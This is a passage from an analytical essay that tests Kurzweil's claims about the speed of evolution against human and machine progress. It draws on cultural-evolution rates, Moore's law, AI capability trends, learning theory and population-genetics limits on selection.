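To compare rates at equal intervals, Perreault fitted a linear mixed model to the logarithms of the rates and the intervals. Such a model fits one straight line to the animals and another to the artefacts, and from each line one can read the typical rate at any interval. It also allows a whole series of measurements, say the pots from one study, to lie above or below the line together. A study with 77 rates therefore doesn't count as 77 independent pieces of evidence. With r in darwins and t in millions of years, his coefficients give

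artefacts: ln r = 1.71 − 0.599 ln t,
animals: ln r = −1.38 − 0.793 ln t.

| Interval | Typical rate, animals | Typical rate, artefacts | Artefacts ÷ animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14,707 darwins (1.5% change) | 21,989 darwins (2.2%) | 1.5 |
| 50 years | about 650 (3%) | about 2,100 (11%) | 3.2 |
| 1,000 years | 61 (6%) | 349 (42%) | 5.7 |

The rates for one year and 1,000 years are Perreault's, and the row for 50 years is calculated from his two lines. The lines cross at an interval of about a month, where animals and artefacts both typically change by about 1 per cent. Beyond that, the ratio of cultural to biological change grows by about 56 per cent each time the interval becomes ten times longer. It would reach 420,000, the ratio of times in Kurzweil's comparison, only at an interval of about 10²⁸ years. That is much too far to extrapolate, but the calculation shows how weakly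 Kurzweil's ratio is related to Perreault's.

The thousand-year figure is more reliable than the one-year figure. Two samples of the same unchanging pottery could easily differ by 2.2 per cent through chance, so the one-year figure may largely compare one kind of error with another. Chance is much less likely to produce a difference of 42 per cent. Both figures also depend on which animals are included. When Perreault dropped the fossils and kept 283 animal rates from more recent populations, the new coefficients imply a lead of about 1.1 over one year and about 8 over a thousand years.

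The slopes also show that change in these technologies slowed down in absolute terms. The total change grows roughly as t to the power 0.4 in an artefact and t to the power 0.2 in an animal, so ten times the time brings 2.5 times the change in artefacts and 1.6 times in animals. Perreault writes that cultural change accumulates at an increasingly fast pace, which is true relative to animals. The artefact exponent of 0.4 is not far from the ½ of a random walk, so on the whole pots and arrowheads seem to have changed in no consistent direction, though somewhat more freely than bodies do.

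Culture's lead is much larger when change is measured per generation. Perreault assumed a human generation of 20 years, whereas some of the animals in his sample live only for months. Per generation, artefacts changed faster at every interval, and his coefficients imply that they changed roughly forty times as fast over a thousand years. He points out that culture lets people change on time scales otherwise open only to short-lived species, while keeping a long childhood and a large brain. But the rating in step 2 uses calendar time, so fast breeding counts in evolution's favour.

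### The transistor as an artefact

The darwin measures how fast size changes. A thinner pot wall may be better, worse or merely fashionable, and the rate is the same in each case. The unit also doesn't cover the appearance of new kinds of things, such as the telephone or the eye, which did not come from a change in the length of something older. Since step 4 is about achievement, Perreault's ratio can't confirm or refute it. His results do show that culture need not change hundreds of thousands of times faster than biology on a quantity measurable in both.

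Perreault's sample probably understates the speed of cultural change as well. When the artefacts at a site change abruptly, archaeologists often cannot tell whether the inhabitants changed their habits or other people moved in. Perreault thinks his data may miss many rapid changes for this reason. He also leaves open whether his findings extend to social norms, institutions or information technology.

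Moore's law allows a rough comparison for information technology. For roughly half a century, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a given area of chip about every two years. If the whole gain came from making transistors smaller, their width shrank by a factor of √2 every two years, or 16 per cent a year, which is about 173,000 darwins. Over a single year, this is only eight times the typical rate for an artefact in Perreault's study, but over fifty years it is about 80 times the rate for a typical artefact and 270 times that for a typical animal.

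Most of that lead comes from sustained change in one direction. Changes in arrowheads reversed, while transistors kept shrinking because their makers knew that smaller was better and could aim for it year after year. If human foresight gives culture an advantage over natural selection, it should appear in long runs of this kind, but they are rare in the archaeological data. Even so, the chip's lead over animals is more than a thousand times smaller than the ratio of times in Kurzweil's comparison.

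### Songs, cars and finches

In a later study, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2020, Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues found that songs, cars, novels and clinical articles changed at about the same pace as Darwin's finches, two moths and a snail. Biologists had followed these animals for decades, hoping to see them evolve. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, the study used 17,094 songs from the American charts between 1960 and 2010, 2,210 car models sold in the United States between 1950 and 2010, 2,203 novels from 1840 to 1890, and 170,577 clinical articles that the British Medical Journal published between 1960 and 2008. In each group, the researchers tracked scores of traits, such as loud guitars, engine power or the amount of grief in novels.

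Leroi's explanation is that people like things to be somewhat new but mostly familiar. Guitar rock goes out of fashion, but musicians never forget how to play it, and it returns to the charts when it sounds fresh again. These swings are fast, but the average barely changes over fifty years. Cosmos' *Modern culture actually isn’t evolving that quickly* quotes the team as attributing the lack of long-term change to "the action of some constraining force". In terms of the exponent n, these traits behave more like something that fluctuates within limits than like transistor technology.

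Much of the apparent contradiction between Perreault's result and that of Lambert and his colleagues comes from the choice of animals and units. Lambert and his colleagues used the haldane, which counts change in standard deviations per generation, and they chose animals that probably mark the upper limit of how fast organisms evolve. In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault objects that these animals have generations of about a year. He thinks researchers should ask how fast a species would evolve if its generations were as long as ours. Leroi answers that a song also has a generation of about a year, counting from its release to the release of the songs it inspires. He agrees with Perreault that even the slowest-changing cultural objects in his own study change faster than human biology.

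Leroi told Inside Science that his team had no data on computers or mobile phones, and that these would almost certainly turn out to evolve very fast. The study is therefore limited as a test of Kurzweil's forecast, which is based on computers. Its data on songs and novels do show that a culture can keep changing for decades with little net change, while people living through it still feel that everything is speeding up.

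Even for pop music, the rate of change depends on what one measures. *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts show that cultural processes are accelerating* (2019) suggests that political opinion may be speeding up in the same way as musical taste. Faster turnover in the charts is compatible with Leroi's finding, because songs can come and go more quickly while still using the same guitars and harmonies.

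Azumagakito, Suzuki and Arita (2018), in *An integrated model of gene-culture coevolution of language mediated by phenotypic plasticity*, simulated how a constraint on culture might work, using 2,000 speakers whose genes and languages evolve together for 10,000 generations. Languages shift quickly over short periods, but each successful conversation pulls a language towards what its speakers can use without effort. Over long periods, languages therefore change slowly enough for the speakers to adapt genetically. Perreault found the opposite pattern in artefacts, whose rate of change rose relative to that of animals over longer intervals. Both results could be right, because a language has to remain learnable, while human biology puts little restriction on the thickness of a pot. But Perreault's rates come from real objects, whereas the simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions.

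### Long-run economic growth

Economists who want a single series that covers all human technology usually use world output, the value of everything people produce in a year. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) described its history as a few long periods of exponential growth with jumps in the growth rate between them. Output doubled about every quarter of a million years among hunters, about every 900 years among farmers, and about every 15 years in the industrial era. The first jump made growth nearly 280 times faster and the second about 60 times. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. However, two jumps are very weak evidence for a third, and they don't show when it would come.

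David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a single curve to estimates of world economic output going back to 10,000 BC. His model included random shocks and allowed the growth rate to rise with the size of the economy. The best fit is hyperbolic, which means the growth rate rises fast enough for output to become infinite at a finite date. The median date is 2047. Roodman does not expect infinite output, but he treats the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than it has seemed during a few generations of steady growth.

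So the same history fits either a series of increasingly fast exponentials or a single hyperbola. On Roodman's curve, the growth rate should be rising now, while on Hanson's account it should stay roughly constant until the next jump. World output grew by about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and has averaged nearer 3 per cent since. This fits Hanson's account better, although the random shocks in Roodman's model could also produce a slow half-century.

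The early figures are also very uncertain because they rest largely on guesses about population, and they are centuries or even millennia apart. If an ancient economy boomed for eighty years and then collapsed, the series would not show it, whereas the boom of the last eighty years dominates the end of the series. Until about 1800, most growth in output came from population growth. World output is good evidence that humanity has expanded faster in the industrial era than before, but it is harder to say how much of this reflects better technology, especially for the earlier periods.

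### The effort behind Moore's law

Moore's law is one of the longest runs of steady exponential progress on record, but sustaining it took much more research effort over time. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of chip density by the number of researchers working on it, which was estimated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. Density kept growing by about 35 per cent a year, but each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity had therefore halved about every ten years. For the American economy as a whole, the paper found that it halved every 13 years.

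These figures imply that density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the effort needed for each doubling doubled about four times. Each doubling therefore took about twice as much effort as the one five doublings earlier.

Chip designers got the better tools that Kurzweil's mechanism relies on, but still needed 18 times the effort to keep up the same growth rate. With a fixed number of researchers, p would have been less than 1 and progress would have slowed. Progress stayed exponential because companies kept hiring more researchers. Exponential progress can't continue forever with human researchers, though it might if machines took over the research.

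The latest doubling of transistor density took 18 times as much research effort as the first, but it added over a million times as many transistors to a given area. A defender of Kurzweil could therefore argue that research became far more productive per transistor, even though it became less productive per doubling. Which measure is better depends on what the transistors are for. Kurzweil states his forecasts in doublings, so the falling productivity per doubling is the relevant figure for testing them.

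For step 6, the price of computation matters more than the density of chips. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu examined 470 graphics processors from 2006 to 2021, the type of chip that runs most AI systems, in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022). They found that the number of calculations per second a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years, and about every 2.1 years for the processors AI researchers tended to use. Over twenty years, doubling every 2.5 years multiplies the computing power a dollar buys by 256, while the yearly doubling that Kurzweil assumed in 1999 would multiply it by about a million.

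That comparison leaves out part of the progress in AI hardware. Newer chips do arithmetic much faster at lower precision, which is precise enough for many AI systems, but counting this would close only part of the four-thousandfold gap. The direction of the error is a bigger problem for Kurzweil than its size. If growth were double exponential, the doubling time would have fallen below a year by now. AI developers did get far more computing power than the price trend alone would have given them, mainly by spending more money.

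### AI systems since 2023

Prices and transistor counts measure what goes into AI, while the Epoch Capabilities Index measures what AI can do. The research institute Epoch AI compiles the index by combining the results of many tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and its GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives that model a score of 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the institute calculates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. Its September 2026 figures show a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, so progress on the index has been roughly steady since it sped up in 2024.

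This conclusion depends on how Epoch AI built the scale. A statistical model places easy and hard tests on one line, but ten points near the top may not represent the same difference in ability as ten points near the bottom. Stretching the upper part of the scale would turn a steady rise into an accelerating one without changing the models' ranking. The index is therefore good evidence of which systems are more capable, but weaker evidence of whether ability itself is accelerating.

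METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half of the time. Length here means how long a skilled person needs for the task. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20 per cent. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimates that METR's stricter horizon, which requires success 80 per cent of the time, doubles every four months or slightly more.

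By these estimates, the time horizon has grown much faster than computing per dollar. Its growth has also accelerated, although two years is a short interval and the estimate depends on the starting date. When the horizon doubles, a system can manage tasks twice as long, of the kinds METR has chosen, while still failing half of them. This doesn't mean that technology in general, or even AI, has become twice as good.

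METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and could give only a lower limit of "at least 16 hours". Until METR has longer tasks, its measurements can't show whether the acceleration that began in 2024 has continued.

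## Whether evolution can be called intelligent, and how to rate its speed

Besides rates of change in pots, finches and computer chips, the first four steps of Kurzweil's argument depend on evolution being an intelligence and on a score that puts people ahead of it. There are good reasons to say that evolution learns, although from very poor feedback and without understanding anything. The score is harder to defend, because evolution's disadvantage varies greatly depending on whether one counts years, generations or trials.

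### Competence without comprehension

Kurzweil calls evolution a "master programmer", but the methods he describes hardly fit the title. Human programmers change several things at once, for a purpose, and then test each change separately. Mutations are random, and the only test is whether the whole organism survives and reproduces, even though its genes also control millions of other features. He writes that if people tried to improve software this way, their programs would collapse from increasing randomness.

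People have described selection as a mind since Darwin. *Natural selection according to Darwin* reports that, in the first edition of *On the Origin of Species*, he habitually wrote as if selection were an intelligent agent, "daily and hourly scrutinising" every variation. The metaphor was awkward for a theory that explained how design could arise without a designer.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that skill does not require understanding. *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”* (Dennett, 2009) takes its title from Robert MacKenzie, a critic who complained in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, one can make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks MacKenzie described the theory correctly, and he finds the same inversion in the mathematician Alan Turing's work. Before Turing, computers were people, who had to understand mathematics to do their jobs.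 Turing realized that one could break the work into mechanical actions that require no understanding. In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, Dennett calls what Darwin and Turing discovered "competence without comprehension".

On this view, one can admire the eye as much as Kurzweil does and still deny that there was a programmer. Whether competence alone counts as intelligence is partly a matter of definition. If it does, a pocket calculator has some intelligence too, and step 1, that evolution is an intelligent process, is true in a rather weak sense.

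Human designers may also differ less from evolution than they seem to. Dennett compares Antoni Gaudí's basilica in Barcelona, the Sagrada Familia, with a similarly shaped termite colony. Gaudí planned the church in advance, while no termite has a plan of the colony. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* objects that this keeps a far-sighted designer for artificial things after Darwin had removed one from nature. It adds that Dennett himself likens the brain to a termite colony. If human invention also consists largely of trying things and keeping what works, people and evolution differ in degree, which helps Kurzweil, who wants to put both on one scale.

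Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, thinks evolution is far less intelligent than a human programmer. His 2007 essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, on the website Read the Sequences, argues that a programmer, unlike natural selection, can design a part in anticipation of parts that don't exist yet, alter interdependent parts together, and learn from a single test case. Yudkowsky admits that he can't explain how brains do this, and doubts that science can.

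He writes "evolutions" in the plural because the evolution of foxes works against that of rabbits, and neither can borrow venomous fangs from snakes. This is a problem for Kurzweil, who gives a single score to millions of separate processes. (Bacteria are an exception. They do pass genes between species, including genes for resistance to antibiotics.)

### What a population can learn

Computer scientists have formalized the resemblance between evolution and learning. In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) pointed out that there was no theory of which mechanisms can evolve in populations of realistic size within a realistic time, and he proposed one. He treats an organism as a rule that turns conditions into responses, such as which proteins to make at a given temperature. The organism's performance is the average benefit of its responses over all the conditions it meets. Each generation can try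 only a limited number of variants, and the population has to come close to the best rule within a limited number of generations. Both numbers may grow only as a fixed power of the size of the problem, not exponentially.

This makes evolution a form of learning from examples, but a population receives only a total mark, while a pupil who gets back a marked exercise can see which answers were wrong. Evolution therefore cannot learn some rules. Suppose the right response depends on whether the number of signals present, out of fifty, is odd or even, and every combination of signals is equally common. A rule that uses only 49 of them is right exactly half the time, no better than guessing, so selection has no partial success to build on. A learner who sees the individual answers can work out which signals matter with ordinary algebra.

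Feldman and Valiant warn that evolution's spectacular results are no reason to look for "some mystical extra power" in it. They describe evolution as "nothing other than a constrained form of computational learning". The constraint is that selection acts on the fate of whole organisms, which carries very little information about which part of the design was at fault. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky informally make a similar complaint.

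Other researchers argue that evolution can also learn how to vary. Watson and Szathmáry suggest in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016) that populations may gain knowledge from past selection that directs later change towards useful outcomes. The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016) uses legs as an example. If the length of each leg varies independently, a taller animal requires several mutations, and an animal with only some of them may be worse off. But if the lengths vary together, one mutation can lengthen all the legs.

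Genes switch one another on and off through connections that evolve, and these connections determine which traits vary together. *Evolutionary Connectionism* describes a calculation for two traits. If selection favours both, a gene that makes them increase together spreads, and if selection favours one and opposes the other, a gene that makes them vary in opposite directions spreads. A simple neural network strengthens and weakens its connections in the same way when it learns from rewards.

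A population can also over-fit to its past environments, much as a neural network can match its training examples and then fail on new ones. *How evolution learns to generalise* finds both that this happens in simulated gene networks and that the usual engineering remedies reduce it. Engineers add noise to the examples or penalize complicated models. In the simulations, a noisy environment and a reproductive cost for each connection between genes made populations better at producing useful new forms.

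Kurzweil had a version of this idea in 1999. He noticed that the layout of light-sensitive cells in the retina has changed more recently than the shape of the eyeball, and he inferred that the genetic code protects the shape against mutation. But ordinary selection would produce the same pattern. Animals with misshapen eyes leave fewer offspring, so the mutations responsible disappear even if they occur just as often. Showing that evolution has learned how to vary requires looking at the variants that arise before selection removes any.

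The evidence so far comes mostly from mathematics and simulation. It shows that selection can shape variation in this way, but not how much of the living world this explains. In The Conversation's *Intelligent design without a creator?* (2016), Watson suggests that where small steps were enough to make an eye, we might conclude that evolution was "very smart" to have found building blocks that made the problem easy. Chemistry may instead have supplied some of the blocks. *Natural Induction* argues that adaptive organization can arise spontaneously without natural selection, in which case evolution wouldn't account for all of it. Even a population that has learned how to vary has no foresight, so its habits of variation help only as long as new problems resemble old ones.

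### A search process as the maker

Kurzweil asked whether an intelligence can create another intelligence more intelligent than itself. If evolution is only a search process that generates variants and keeps the better ones, it would no longer be an example. Step 5, in which a made intelligence has already surpassed its maker, would be true only in the trivial sense that any intelligence exceeds a maker that has none.

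If a process without understanding produced human beings, then a maker can produce an ability without having or understanding it. This answers one old objection to intelligent machines, but someone who believes that engineers can build only what they understand can still reply that evolution isn't an engineer. Kurzweil would then have to show that people can also make things without understanding them, perhaps by running searches of their own.

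### Scoring by the clock

Step 2 measures an intelligence by what it achieves per unit of time. Kurzweil defends this by pointing out that most IQ tests have a time limit. But an IQ test gives everyone the same questions, and each person works alone, whereas evolution and humanity worked on different problems, with billions of participants each. Testers also don't divide scores by time, so someone who needs twice as long doesn't get half the IQ. Some tests, such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, can be given without a time limit. Speed matters, as Kurzweil says, but whether a person can solve a problem at all is a separate question.

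If we measured intelligence by achievement per year, we would have to call some bacteria far more intelligent than the chemists who design drugs against them. Doctors began using methicillin, a penicillin that chemists had altered to withstand bacterial defences, around 1960. British researchers reported resistant staphylococci in 1961, whereas a new antibiotic commonly takes ten years or more to develop.

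That verdict seems wrong. The chemists had the harder task, since an antibiotic must kill bacteria and spare the patient, while a bacterium only has to survive. The dates are also misleading. Geneticists have since traced methicillin resistance to bacteria that lived on hedgehogs long before anyone made the drug, so most of what happened in 1961 was the spread of resistance that already existed. The chemists also started from something that had already evolved, because penicillin comes from a mould.

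Bacteria can also evolve new solutions quickly. In a 2016 experiment, Michael Baym and colleagues at Harvard Medical School let *E. coli* spread across a table-sized dish with bands of increasingly strong antibiotic. In less than two weeks, mutants were growing at about a thousand times the dose that had stopped their ancestors.

Kurzweil concedes that evolution can be smarter than people when it runs fast, which covers such cases, though he expects people to prevail against disease in the end. The concession lets the rating stand, but evolution uses the same method in bacteria and elephants. If it scores above a team of chemists in bacteria and close to zero in elephants, the score depends mainly on how fast the organisms breed and how many of them there are.

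A simple calculation shows how much population size matters. Suppose that resistance requires a particular mutation, which occurs once in ten billion cell divisions, and that cells divide every hour.

| | A single line of cells | A flask of ten billion cells |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of trials | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Generations | 10 billion | 1 |
| Elapsed time | 1.1 million years | 1 hour |

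The search is equally blind in both columns, but the flask's rating per year is ten billion times as high. A measure of how clever a method is should rate both the same, as a rating per trial would. Chemists do well on a per-trial rating because, even if they screen a million compounds to find one drug, they make only one ten-thousandth as many trials as the bacteria in the flask.

Counting trials is also difficult, because a chemist rejects many compounds in thought before testing any. Counting only laboratory tests leaves out this thinking but still gives people credit for its results. The human advantage shrinks if every discarded idea counts as a trial, but by an unknown amount.

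Generations are easier to count. There have been about 400 human generations in 10,000 years. Evolution would have had 4.2 billion generations in 4.2 billion years if they averaged a year each, which is probably too long because most of our ancestors were single cells. On that assumption, humanity's advantage in time would be a factor of about ten million, compared with 420,000 when counted in years. Kurzweil's choice of calendar time therefore favours evolution in this comparison, though it puts the chemists at a disadvantage.

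But a human generation contains far more learning than a genetic one. According to *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023), the animals of one generation in an ordinary species perform many billions of steps of learning during their lives. All of that learning disappears when they die, and differences in reproduction then slightly change the balance of traits. People, however, pass on much of what they learn. Comparing 400 human generations with 400 generations of mice therefore means comparing a large amount of accumulated learning with 400 slight adjustments.

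Faster evolution doesn't guarantee more achievement either. One of Kurzweil's own examples is Network Tierra, in which the biologist Thomas Ray let simulated organisms compete for space and energy on 150 computers. Single-celled forms evolved into multicellular ones with what he calls "at least modest increases in diversity". The simulation ran fast, but its environment, whose simplicity he names as a limitation, gave the organisms few problems to solve.

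### How fast selection can work

Step 3 puts evolution's IQ "only infinitesimally greater than zero". Population genetics allows something more definite, because selection is simple enough for its speed to be calculated. For a variant with advantage s in a population of N, Yudkowsky gives the formulas

generations to spread to everyone = 2 ln(N) ÷ s,
chance of spreading at all = 2s.

A variant that gives 3 per cent more offspring takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, and 875 through one of 500,000. Its chance of spreading is only 6 per cent, since most new variants disappear by chance while still rare.

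The variant can take longer to appear than to spread. In a population of a million, with one error per hundred million letters per generation, a particular mutation turns up about once in a hundred generations. Each new copy has a 6 per cent chance of succeeding, so the first successful one takes about 1,700 generations to arrive, and then another 920 to spread. In a population of a billion, the wait shrinks to about two generations, but the spread takes nearly 1,400. A population a thousand times larger therefore cuts the total time only roughly in half.

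Adaptations with several parts take longer still. Yudkowsky imagines a variant B that gives a 5 per cent advantage, but only to organisms that also have A. While only 1 per cent of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05 per cent and its chance of spreading is 0.1 per cent. In practice B spreads only after A is common, and anything that depends on B spreads only after B is common.

J. B. S. Haldane, who had introduced the darwin, asked in *The Cost of Natural Selection* (1957) how many such replacements a population could afford. A new variant replaces an old one because carriers of the old one die or fail to breed. Let p be the share of the population with the new variant. In the simplest case, p grows by sp(1 − p) per generation, and the share lost to selection is s(1 − p). The loss per unit of growth in p is therefore 1/p, and adding this up from the starting share p₀ to 1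 gives

total cost = ln(1/p₀).

The advantage s cancels out because strong selection causes more deaths per generation but finishes sooner. If the variant starts at one in a million, total deaths come to about 14 times the size of the population, spread over the whole replacement. Haldane took 30 times as a typical figure, to allow for organisms with two copies of each gene, in which a recessive variant spreads very slowly at first. He then assumed that a population could lose about a tenth of its members to this kind of selection in each generation, so one replacement would take 300 generations. At that rate, there would have been time for fewer than 900 replacements since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about six and a half million years ago.

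Motoo Kimura, another geneticist, converted this cost into information in 1961. When a variant goes from one in a million to universal, the information gained is the same as from picking one of a million equally likely possibilities, about 20 bits. The cost is about 14, so each unit of cost corresponds to 1.44 bits. Kimura estimated the cost per generation at about a fifth of the population's number, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that higher organisms had gained around 100 million bits since the start of the Cambrian, 500 million years ago.

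Kimura's figure works out to 0.2 bits a year. A programmer who writes ten working lines a day, each worth perhaps 50 bits, produces 125,000 bits in a working year, about 600,000 times as many. This is surprisingly close to Kurzweil's ratio of 420,000, and bits are the closest his argument could come to a common scale. But bits measure how many alternatives a process has ruled out, not how valuable the result is. Kimura's figure is also for a single lineage. If eight million species each gained information at that rate, together they would match about thirteen programmers.

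The physicist David MacKay reached much higher limits in his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). In his model, a genome has G positions, each right or wrong, and fitness is the number of right ones. The fitter half of the offspring survive in each generation. A population gains about one bit per generation without sex, but can gain on the order of √G with it. Siblings inherit different mixtures of their parents' genes, so their fitness varies by something like √G, and selecting the fitter half turns much of that variation into higher average fitness.

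| Calculation | Main assumptions | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane | Each gene adds its own cost; a tenth of the population lost per generation | 1 replacement per 300 generations |
| Kimura | Similar costs; about a fifth lost per generation | 0.29 bits per generation |
| MacKay, without sex | The fitter half survive | about 1 bit per generation |
| MacKay, with sex | The fitter half survive; effects of genes add up; large population; G = 100 million | around 10,000 bits per generation |

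Most of the difference comes from how deaths are counted. Haldane counted the deaths for each gene separately, but if organisms compete for a fixed number of places, one death can remove many inferior variants at once. Species such as cod, which lay millions of eggs, can also lose far more than a tenth of each generation without dying out.

MacKay's limit also depends on favourable conditions. Real genes interact, so a variant that helps in one combination may do harm in another, and populations are often small. If selection had kept up 10,000 bits per generation, a species could have perfected 100 million positions in about 10,000 generations, and the fossil record shows nothing like that. Evolution mostly ran far below this maximum. The calculations therefore support a low score for slow-breeding animals, but not a single score for evolution, since different reasonable assumptions change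 the limit by a factor of more than 30,000.

### As much or more

Step 4 is the claim that people have achieved as much as evolution, or more. Yudkowsky lists human achievements that biology doesn't match, including steel, rockets, transistors and nuclear power plants, and says that evolution has produced a freely rotating wheel only three times. But he concedes that nobody in 2007 could build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly. A butterfly assembles itself from leaves and nectar, repairs some of its own damage and makes more butterflies. A rocket can reach the Moon but does none of this. People and evolution have each achieved things the other hasn't, so ranking them requires a way to weigh different kinds of achievement, which Kurzweil's argument doesn't provide.

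Synthetic biologists have been trying to close part of this gap, starting with the simplest cells. In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States synthesized a bacterial genome about a million letters long and transferred it into a cell of a related species, which then lived and divided under the new genome's control. The team had largely copied the genome from nature, and evolution had made the cell. In 2016 the institute reduced the genome to 473 genes, the smallest of any free-living organism then known, but its researchers still didn't know what 149 of them did. By 2025 no laboratory had used non-living parts to assemble a cell that could feed, grow and keep dividing. People remain well behind what evolution had achieved on this task by the time of the last universal common ancestor, though they have been working on it for only a few decades.

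In 1999 Kurzweil avoided the comparison by relying on the forecast that machines will surpass people, which made his argument circular. The circularity is hard to see because he changes tense. He puts the victory over evolution in the future, but in the next sentence he says human intelligence is already far more intelligent than its creator.

He offers separate support for the forecast, saying that few serious observers believe computers will never surpass human intelligence. If that is good evidence, it supports the forecast directly, and the comparison with evolution adds nothing.

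The 1999 version also assigns credit inconsistently. It credits people with whatever their machines will achieve, because people made the machines. By the same rule, evolution should get credit for everything people achieve, including the machines, so people could never surpass it. To avoid this, Kurzweil has to count only what each maker did without its products' help. Humanity's total would then exclude anything that machines discover or design on their own.

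The 1990 version avoids both problems because it relies on the progress people had already made. It also requires much less. If step 2 is right to divide achievement by time, people score higher than evolution once their achievements exceed one part in 420,000 of evolution's. A reader who thinks a living cell is worth more than all human engineering could still accept that, provided the two can be measured on a common scale.

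## What four billion years show about how hard intelligence is to make

People who reject Kurzweil's scoring of evolution can still use the history of life to argue about machines. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, which suggests that intelligence may not be very hard to make, but it took about four billion years, which suggests that it may be. Both arguments judge the difficulty of a task from one success on one planet, and most of the dispute is about how misleading that success might be.

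### The argument from a blind designer

In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared artificial intelligence with flight. Long before people built aircraft, birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote his conclusion that intelligent animals should likewise give us "great confidence" that we will soon build intelligent machines.

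The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divides the argument into two premises and a conclusion:

- (a) Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
- (b) If evolution produced it, people can produce it too, before long.
- (c) So, unless something stops them, people will produce it before long.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries. Disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention might stop people. He supports (b) by arguing that evolution reached human intelligence without foresight, so designers who can plan ahead should be able to get there much faster. This argument doesn't depend on Kurzweil's steps 2 to 4, because it doesn't involve giving evolution a score.

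One can accept (a) and still reject (b), for example by holding that evolution had supernatural help or an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers therefore suggests adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. Anyone who thinks that evolution was extraordinarily lucky then has to reject (a) instead. This makes the argument clearer, but (a) is no longer a plain fact of biology, because fossils and genes show that evolution produced us but don't show how much luck was involved.

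Foresight doesn't guarantee (b) either. The Sun fuses hydrogen without a plan, and physicists understand how, but after more than seventy years of research nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant. The Sun's fuel is compressed by the gravity of 330,000 Earths, which engineers don't have. A blind process can succeed because it has resources that designers lack, and evolution had trials in organisms across a whole planet.

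Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two ways to argue from evolution that AI is feasible. Engineers could repeat evolution inside a computer, if they had enough computing power. Or they could use some other method, in which case evolution is only evidence that the problem isn't extremely difficult. The second argument assumes that engineers can solve any problem evolution could solve without great luck. They point out that this optimism needs evidence too. Someone optimistic enough about engineers wouldn't need the appeal to evolution, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that are too hard for evolution.

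### How much of the time went into intelligence

Four billion years is a poor measure of how long intelligence took to evolve. For most of that time there were no animals, and so no nerve cells. The human brain expanded much later still. A little over three million years ago, our ancestors' brains were about 450 cubic centimetres, not much larger than a chimpanzee's. The average today is about 1,350.

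| Period | Length (rounded) | Share of 4.2 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| Last universal common ancestor to the first animals | 3.6 billion years | 86% |
| First animals to the present | 600 million years | 14% |
| Since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees | 6.5 million years | 0.15% |
| Tripling of the human brain | 3 million years | 0.07% |

Kurzweil's comparison depends heavily on the period chosen. The ratio of times falls from 420,000 to 60,000 if we count from the first animals, and to 300 if we count the tripling of the brain. That tripling took about 120,000 generations, enough for roughly 400 gene replacements under Haldane's strict limit on the speed of evolution. If Haldane was right, the difference between an ape's brain and ours depends on fairly few changes.

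Even after animals appeared, selection did not consistently favour intelligence. A larger brain uses more energy and usually takes longer to mature, and an animal that is likely to die young gains little from being able to learn. Shulman and Bostrom add that selection acts on many traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defences against parasites that keep evolving. An engineer could select for intelligence alone.

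The first 3.6 billion years may still be relevant. Eric Baum, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, argues that the genome's organization, which is much older than nerve cells, already gave evolution a useful way of representing designs. Engineers have electricity, so they can skip the chemistry that supplies cells with energy, but they may have to find their own substitute for a genome that varies in useful ways.

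### A trillion planets

Luck is a more serious problem for the argument, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where evolution had produced intelligence. Suppose that a trillion planets in the universe have life. If intelligence is easy to evolve, it appears on half of them, giving 500 billion civilizations. If it is hard, it appears on one in a million, which still gives a million civilizations. Suppose also that we start out thinking the two cases are equally likely.

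An astronomer who picked one of these planets at random and found a civilization there would have excellent evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve. The chance of such a find is one in two if intelligence is easy and one in a million if it is hard, so the find would change the odds from even to 500,000 to 1 in favor of easy. But we did not pick the Earth at random, and every civilization, in either universe, finds that evolution succeeded on its own planet. Our finding is certain in both cases, so it leaves the odds even.

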